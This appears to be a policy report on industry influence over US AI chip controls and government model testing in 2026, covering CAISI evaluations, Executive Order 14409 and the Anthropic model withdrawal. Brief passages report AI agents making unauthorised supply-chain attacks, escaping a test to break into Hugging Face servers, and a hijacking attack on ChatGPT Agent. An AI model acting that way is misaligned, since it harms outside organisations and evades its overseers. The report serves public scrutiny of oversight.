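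The issue became a scandal in November 2026, when press leaks revealed a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore-based firm Megaspeed. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect that she has connections to Chinese intelligence, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), citing The Hill, reports that Jensen Huang had acknowledged an affair. Rhodium Group says he resigned on November 12 at the request of Nvidia's board.

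The reports about the Commerce Department are more directly relevant to industry's influence. Besides pausing its investigation of Megaspeed, the department reportedly delayed for months a proposal to add the firm to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies, although Bessent and others pressed it to act. The department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on November 23, and Nvidia reinstated Huang the same day. Sacks and Elon Musk had cast doubt on the spying allegation, and Sacks presented Huang's removal as a win for allies of Anthropic, which favours tighter chip controls.

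In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

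Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted its technology or violated export controls. He said he had given Alice Huang no sensitive information about the company and did not think she was a spy. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips, after Megaspeed blocked some efforts to inspect shipments, and that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling. The Justice Department is also investigating.

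Senators of both parties were hostile. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, alleged that Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people", lied to investors and "perhaps lied to government regulators" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's admission shows that the earlier denial of diversion was wrong, but the hearing did not establish whether he knew that at the time.

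Warren had earlier objected that Huang dined privately with Republicans after declining to testify at a public hearing on AI (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang disclosed at the hearing that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the company's board about his return. Senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing board members, and the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

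By then the government had tightened the rules. On November 15, BIS released its rule on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal, but officials had been working on it for some time. On the day Huang resigned, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule was nearly finished.

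The licence requirement applies when an exporter knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, equal to about 760 H200 chips, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

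BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. This kept the drafting away from BIS, which Nvidia's general counsel had reportedly contacted about Megaspeed, but it may also have excluded people who could have spotted mistakes. Morrison Foerster says that parts of the rule surprised industry and that BIS makes "contestable" assertions in it about whether existing data centres were ever legal. The rule took effect on November 19, and companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment.

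## The Commerce Department's testing agreements with AI developers

Nvidia shared what it knew with officials mainly through lobbying and private meetings. The Commerce Department has a more orderly arrangement for AI models. Developers give a small government centre access to new models, often before release, along with explanations, and officials there test the models and produce the findings. Developers still have some influence over the results, because they take part voluntarily and the centre can test an unreleased model only if its developer provides it.

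### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department kept it inside NIST and said it would work regularly with other parts of Commerce, including BIS. It also gave the centre the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

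The centre took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump signed the order on terminology, which the Commerce Department dates to September 29, 2026.

The centre has announced agreements with five developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

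| Date | Developers | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after public release |
| By May 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI (renegotiated) | Changes to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan |
| May 5, 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Tests before and after release, joint research, and support for testing in classified settings |

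The published terms of the agreements are brief. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing. The May announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, doesn't state how long CAISI has access to each model or whether a developer can block publication.

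By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST says developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. These versions are useful because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and a test of the public version might record only the refusal. Only the developer can supply such a version of a closed model.

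### The test of OpenAI's o1

The US centre and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model together in late 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Before release, OpenAI gave both institutes access for a limited period to a version that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one. This version had trouble using software tools, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added ways for it to recover from errors. They practised on a separate set of tasks, ran the full tests, fixed more problems and ran the tests again.

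For the hacking tests, the Americans used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges that Stanford researchers had taken from four competitions. In each challenge, the model must find and submit a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking into a system or cracking a code. The testers' software sent o1 a description of the task, ran the command in its reply, and sent back the result. This continued until the model succeeded or had sent 100 messages. It had ten attempts at each challenge.

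The British institute chose 47 tasks for its tests. Fifteen came from a public competition, and the institute's staff and outside experts had written the other 32 privately, partly to reduce the risk that a model had been trained on them. Each institute ran its own tests, and both compared o1 with earlier OpenAI models and versions of Anthropic's Claude.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
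| US: hacking challenges solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| US: the same challenges, average success on a single attempt | 35% | 30% |
| UK: hacking tasks at the level of a technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | 36% | 46% |
| US: improvement of a machine-learning model, where 100% matches the best human result | 48% | 49% |
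| UK: software engineering tasks | 50% | 67% |

(The joint report's introduction gives o1's apprentice score as 46 percent, but its detailed results and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both give 36.)

o1 was ahead in the American hacking test and behind in the British one, but both gaps are fairly uncertain. The standard error on each of the American ten-attempt scores was about 8 percentage points, though o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography. Changing only the number of attempts moved o1's score from 35 to 45 percent, so an official who wants to set a limit on a model's hacking ability would have to specify the number of attempts as well as the score.

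The results are less useful for judging military relevance. The British institute rated its tasks on a skill scale that runs up to a well-resourced nation state. Most tasks tested the two lowest skill levels, only two tasks reached expert level, and none reached either of the nation-state levels. The tests could therefore indicate whether o1 might help a beginner, but they could show little about whether it would help a foreign intelligence service. The testers also warned against treating the results as a sign that o1 was safe or suitable for release.

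The institutes shared their findings with OpenAI before it released o1 on December 5, and published them on December 18. The British institute decided not to publish its biology results.

### What reaches the public

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that outside evaluators need the company's approval to publish results from pre-release testing (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). OpenAI also has the final say on what goes into its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. These answers covered outside evaluators in general, and it isn't clear whether the government's agreement with OpenAI has the same terms.

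OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 shows how much can depend on the developer's account. CAISI had tested the model's biology and hacking abilities, using a launch version and one with fewer refusals. OpenAI summarised the results in a few sentences, without scores. On hacking, for instance, it wrote that CAISI's experts saw a "marginal increase" over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

According to the same document, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 percent of the expert-level tasks in the British tests within five attempts, up from 71.4 percent for GPT-5.4. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Readers can check OpenAI's summary of these tests against the British institute's own published account, but they have no such account for the American tests. As of early December 2026, the most recent evaluation devoted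 to an American model in NIST's list of the centre's publications was the one of o1.

This secrecy may harm export decisions less than it seems to, because officials can see the full results even when the public can't. Under Milgrom's reasoning about withheld facts, a seller gains by hiding bad results only from people who don't know the results exist. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, as it does with the advisory committees' closed meetings.

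Developers have reasons to cooperate besides a good review, such as learning about security flaws in their products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. Its staff then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI model. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

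That work helped OpenAI and its customers, but it makes the centre's position more awkward. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The centre's staff may therefore help a developer fix a product and, a month later, assess that developer's next model for security risks. People who work closely with a company to fix its problems may find it harder to report that the fixes were inadequate.

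### How secret knowledge enters

Companies don't need security clearances under this arrangement, because government experts can apply what they know to the test results. In the o1 evaluation, specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's attempts. They commented on how realistic the challenges were and what the model's strengths might mean for real operations. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

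The centre now gets much of this help through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it convenes. Members come from across the government and regularly give feedback on evaluations. A developer can therefore contribute to the capability assessment without learning which foreign programmes worry the experts.

Nuclear weapons risks are harder to test openly because much of the relevant physics and engineering is secret by law. A tester without clearance could neither write a searching question about bomb design nor grade the answer. Developers can supply the model, but people with access to the secrets have to judge its answers. Executive Order 14409 takes a similar approach to hacking by giving the NSA a part in a classified test. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, and its mission statement lists cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons as the risks to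 concentrate on, but not nuclear weapons. The statement does list the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, among the agencies CAISI works with to develop and conduct evaluations.

### Testing Chinese models without their developers

The centre publishes much more about Chinese models, which it tests without help from their developers. It has assessed models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. In 2025 NIST called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though less capable than the leading American models.

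In July 2026 the US and British institutes tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, and published their results a week after its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the American models that were best at hacking:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws, out of 41, for which the model built an attack that could run any code | 0 | 20 on average |
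| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind on these tests, but the size of the gap is less certain. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their usual tests and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on the 41 browser flaws alone. They also limited each attempt on the network to 100 million tokens, and UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* separately reports that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears. Moonshot might have been able to suggest a better set-up, and would have had good reason to.

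The comparison also depended on American developers' cooperation, because the institutes tested the American closed models with their safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. This was a fair way to compare ability, but it overstates the practical difference for an adversary. A foreign hacker who signs up for an American model gets the version with safeguards, whereas Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3. To judge foreign availability, officials would need to compare what each model lets an adversary do in practice.

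Unfavourable findings about Chinese models help American developers sell their own, because a customer choosing between the two can read a government report that the Chinese one is weaker. The centre's mission also includes ensuring American dominance of international standards, which gives sceptics some reason to doubt that it judges foreign competitors neutrally.

In a dispute about controls, though, the same findings can hurt American developers. A report that the best Chinese model is far behind makes a control on American models look more worthwhile and weakens the kind of argument about rival models that Anthropic made in June. So a developer might welcome the Kimi K3 assessment when selling its models but regret it when lobbying against controls.

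British results provide a partial check on the American centre's findings, since Britain has less to gain from American sales. In July 2026 UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models that it considered candidates for the best at hacking. It found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These results also show Chinese models behind, but a reader who saw only the phrase "significantly below" in the Kimi K3 assessment might not guess that the lead was a matter of months.

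### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, also relies on voluntary access, and developers have given it a lot of access. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of their restrictions, and internal rules on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor users for dangerous requests, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that they could keep working. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its software and retrained some of its filters in response.

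CyberScoop reports that Anthropic also said it had given American and British government researchers access to its system for detecting jailbreaks and to Claude at several stages of development. The British institute announced an expanded partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and one with Microsoft on the day CAISI announced its own.

The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). By May 2024, within about a year of its founding, the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

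UK AISI also publishes findings that developers are unlikely to welcome. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. OpenAI could respond by giving the institute less access next time. Doing so might make a developer look as though it had something to hide, which probably gives the institute some protection, but only as long as the public knows that the tests take place.

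Government testing also carries risks. In 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real supply-chain attack during the incident. A government that asks for models with their safeguards removed has to be able to contain them, and a centre with an eighth of the British institute's budget may struggle to afford this.

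### Staff who move between testers and developers

Governments often recruit testers from the companies whose models they test. UK AISI advertises that its staff includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at US AISI in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving government.

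A tester who hopes to work for a developer has some reason to stay on good terms with it, but these moves don't show that anyone's judgement was biased. Someone who used to work for a developer may also be the best person to notice that a company has chosen a test that makes its model look good.

US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests or those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. An employee who owns a large stake in an AI developer would normally have to stay out of tests of its models. The law is hard to apply to an employee who has no job offer from a developer but hopes to get one in two years.

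### The White House reporting line

Even if the centre stayed independent of every company, elected officials could still influence its findings. The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported on November 8, 2026, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account from The Information, in which the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

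The centre had little stable leadership to resist such a change. In April the department hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer replaced Cairncross in November, according to *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

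Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, and that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. The White House would have a reason to play down an American model's dangers if it wanted to promote American AI, or to exaggerate them if it was quarrelling with the developer. Others see an advantage in the move, because a centre closer to the President might get more attention and money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, which could reflect a wish for competent testing, a preference for voluntary tests over licensing, or both.

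The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. This is too broad, because NIST's list includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on August 14, and two newer documents under the CAISSI name. One is draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its users, open for comment until February 2027. The gap is in published evaluations of American models, which both the developers and the White House have reasons not to want published. A legal deadline for publishing at least the scores and test conditions, with exceptions for secrets, would make it harder for either to suppress a result.

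## The classified benchmark and unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409

The Commerce Department's centre tests models under agreements with individual developers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second, more formal review for models that are unusually good at hacking, and gave the leading role to an intelligence agency, the NSA. The test is classified, although the order is public. The White House has shown some developers the rules for taking part but has refused to publish them.

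### Section 3, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department is only one of the offices they must consult.

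The agencies first build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and for setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share the assessments with developers and researchers as they see fit. The process measures only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold.

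The NSA's director then makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science adviser and other officials. The phrase "such a determination" could mean either setting the threshold or designating a particular model. The law firm Ropes & Gray treats the director as the gatekeeper. The ambiguity matters only if the director can look beyond a model's score, because a developer whose model narrowly passed could then lobby the director.

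The benchmark measures capability, and the NSA can use its secret knowledge of what is militarily relevant when it sets the threshold. Section 3 doesn't mention foreign availability, so an American model could be covered even if anyone could download an equally capable Chinese one. This omission would be a serious flaw in an export ban, but it matters less in a review that only delays a release.

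Finally, the agencies design "a voluntary framework with AI developers". Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early.

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The order makes access subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service warns that developers who take part may also face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own attempts to make it misbehave.

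### How voluntary it is

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Just Security, the administration would have needed an existing statute to rely on, or a new one from Congress, to create such a requirement lawfully.

However, the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. A developer deciding whether to volunteer therefore knows that officials could also use export controls. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

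Critics on the right and left say the order amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it in late June as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". But section 3 does not give the NSA a licensing agency's power to refuse a release, so the criticism fits the government's combined powers better than it fits the order.

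### Where developers have a say

Developers' influence varies a good deal from step to step. The last column uses the five degrees of participation, from supplying data to sharing in the decision.

| Step in section 3 | Who decides | Developers' part |
|---|---|---|
| Building the test | Government agencies | None in the text |
| Setting the threshold and designating models | NSA director | None |
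| Asking whether a model qualifies | NSA director | Supplying data |
| Giving access for up to 30 days | The developer chooses whether to take part | Supplying data |
| Designing the framework | Agencies, "with AI developers" | Helping to write the criteria, for procedure only |
| Choosing trusted partners | Government and developer together | Sharing in the decision |

The order thus gives developers no part in deciding whether their own models are dangerous enough to cover, which is the finding they have the strongest reason to influence. They have more say over procedure. Companies helped write the framework, even though the phrase "with AI developers" could simply mean that it governs dealings with them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from September 9, reports that the White House shared a draft and industry sent back "red lines", or marked-up changes.

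Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results than testing an early version, but by then the developer has planned its launch. Reviewers who find something alarming have little time to persuade the developer to change its plans.

According to the same Axios report, the final text has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The omission stood out because in July OpenAI models had escaped an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Neither the draft nor the companies' edits are public, so outsiders can't tell whether officials never considered such a process or companies asked them to drop it.

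### What early access is worth

The order's two reasons for choosing trusted partners are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 also suggests making covered models available to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A hospital becomes safer if it uses a covered model to find the holes in its network before criminals get the same model.

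A software company with early access to a model also gains an advantage over its competitors, because it can fix its products before they fix theirs and have new services ready on the day the public gets the model. In late June, OpenAI agreed at the government's request to limit its new models to vetted partners, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that is suing for the framework's release. OpenAI launched one of those models, GPT-5.6, on July 9, giving the partners a head start of about two weeks.

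Ropes & Gray expects the choice of partners to have "significant competitive implications" and perhaps create a tier of companies with preferential access. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, lists groups harmed by not knowing who the partners are: rival companies don't know what the partners know, customers can't tell whether their suppliers have access, and independent open-source programmers have no apparent way to become partners.

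The developer benefits too, since early access is a favour it can offer to a large customer or an investor. A government-approved list would make the favour look like a security decision. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners beyond its two purposes. It doesn't require anyone to publish the partners' names, and it doesn't bar a developer from nominating a company in which it has a stake.

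A company normally decides by itself who sees an unreleased product. Partner selection is the only step where developers share in the decision, but it also gives the government a say in what had been a private commercial choice. The order would be stronger with a published list of partners and a rule on financial ties, and developers could keep their role under both.

### What NSPM-11 adds

Trump issued the related National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11) on June 5. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies. This could include information sharing, technical support, and joint testing, research and development.

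Joint testing would give companies a larger role than section 3 does, because their staff would help produce the findings. But it is meant to protect AI technology from attackers, and the Congressional Research Service doesn't connect it with the designation of covered models.

The memorandum also directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA therefore has several relationships with the same few developers. Its director decides which of their models to cover, its AI Security Center works with them on security, and its staff are among the intended users of their products. An agency that depends on a supplier may hesitate to annoy it, even if none of the agency's officials has money at stake.

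### The August preview

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. On August 3 an unnamed White House official confirmed this to reporters but would not describe the contents. The official added that the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's complaint.

Officials showed the framework to selected companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with "a variety of smaller companies". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds Google and cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. Axios reports that those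 present could not scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely largely on memory.

Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. This differs slightly from Forlini's list, but in all the accounts the leading developers saw the text and most of the industry did not.

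Some people in the industry feared that companies that hadn't been briefed would stay out of the review because they knew too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Many of those companies have less advanced systems that the framework probably doesn't cover. The lack of a briefing is most likely to hurt companies close behind the leaders, which may soon build a covered model and can't prepare for a review they haven't read about.

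The framework exempts open-weight models, though officials said at the preview that they might add them later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The exemption spares companies that publish such models a delay, but Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

Mitchell also notes that Nvidia is a leading American developer of open-weight models, and that Jensen Huang had met Trump, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary the week before. No public evidence connects those meetings with the exemption. But the exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall weights once they are published, which makes a check before release more important for open models than for closed ones.

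### The coalition letter

On September 9, a coalition of 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking for the framework's release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy non-profit, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology and published it. The signatories ranged from the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute to the consumer group Public Citizen.

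They asked the administration to disclose the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" and to give policymakers in Congress full access while they work on AI legislation. They accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models.

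Secrecy gives the companies that have seen the rules an advantage, but it doesn't show that they shaped the rules in their favour. The companies' red-line edits are closer to evidence of regulatory capture, but they show only that companies asked for changes. Publishing the draft alongside the final text would let anyone see which requests succeeded.

### The case for secrecy

According to Mitchell, the administration's defenders have cited national security and said the document is still changing. The security argument for keeping the test itself secret is strong. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to pass them, or to fail them if it wanted to avoid designation. A foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the NSA takes most seriously, and perhaps which American systems are vulnerable to those attacks.

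Publishing the exact threshold would also be risky, because a developer might aim for a score just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20.

But none of this explains why the procedure has to be secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The order likewise classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An examination board can publish its syllabus and marking rules without revealing the questions. The British institute's part of the o1 evaluation came close to this, with published scores but mostly private tasks.

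Officials could similarly publish how a developer applies, what it has to provide, who conducts the review and how they choose partners. For the threshold, they could describe in general terms the abilities that concern them, such as completing an attack on a defended network without human help, and keep the score secret. A developer would then have a fair idea of whether its model would reach the threshold.

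The fact that the document is still changing is a weaker reason not to publish it. BIS has revised its chip thresholds several times in published rules, and exporters have coped.

The lack of published test results for American models may also be deliberate. About a week after the order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing such results.

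### What was known by December

Protect Democracy has tried to obtain the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. On August 7 it asked four agencies for the text, the names of the participants and the legal authority, and on September 1 it sued. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, but they revealed very little. At the end of October, the national cyber director's office declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the non-profit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Reed (2026) reports in *White House withholds AI testing framework records* that the office withheld all 30 records,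 citing national security. That is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified.

By early December, the order was still the only substantive official text. The rest of the information came from unnamed people who had attended or heard about the meetings. Axios published most of it in *Scoop* (2026), on August 4, and in a September report.

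| Point | Official text of the order | Leaked accounts of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and a national security risk, with neither term clearly defined |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned in section 3 | Excluded |
| Who reviews | NSA director makes the determination | Officials from several offices |
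| Conditions of access | Confidentiality, security and intellectual property protections | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Government and developer select them | No names, and no word on whether foreign governments qualify |
| Public incident reports | Not mentioned | No process |

The accounts may be incomplete, since some of the sources were working from memory and may have had their own reasons to talk. They also don't fully match the order, which bases coverage on a measured threshold, whereas one source told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling industry "you know what I mean". The framework may leave the numbers to the classified benchmark. If it doesn't, coverage depends on officials' judgement, and the developers who speak to them most often will be best able to predict it.

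The limits on employees' access could make taking part burdensome. Nolan reads them as restricting the developer's own staff, who might lose access to their best model for up to 30 days. The limits would also address a risk that many earlier proposals overlooked, that of a company using a dangerous model internally long before releasing it.

In mid-October, after the White House had reached a separate accord with AI companies, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The British institute depends on that sharing to test unreleased American models.

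## The withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the cryptography findings

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA and the developers a written procedure, though few people have read all of it. Officials made two other major judgements in 2026 without such a procedure. In June, a finding by Amazon led the Commerce Department to restrict Anthropic's two most capable models. Later in the year, developers told the government that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used encryption. The developers had to decide for themselves that the findings mattered before any official knew about them.

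### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, relayed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the order came within about a day.

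| Date (2026, Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11–12 | Amazon's finding reaches the Treasury Secretary |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| June 12, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering at least one customer |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues over the order |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
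| Late June | OpenAI limits its new models to vetted partners at the government's request |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to both models |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The 9:59 p.m. entry comes from Willison (2026), who was sending the model a test message every minute.

The letter cited two legal powers, according to the cybersecurity site HEAL Security. The first, in the 2018 export control act, lets BIS set interim controls on emerging technologies. The second lets it require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence body will use it. The second power does not fit the public explanation well, because anyone who learns a jailbreak can use it. Officials may have had a particular foreign user in mind, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the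 concern.

### Whose evidence it was

Amazon was partly a competitor of Anthropic. It develops its own models, and Rasser lists it with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta among the companies that any review should cover. But it also invests in Anthropic, supplies it, and sells its models to cloud customers, so the shutdown cost Amazon money too. No public evidence suggests that Amazon reported the jailbreak for commercial reasons. The weakness was in how officials handled the report, because Rasser could not establish whether any third party had validated the claims before the government acted.

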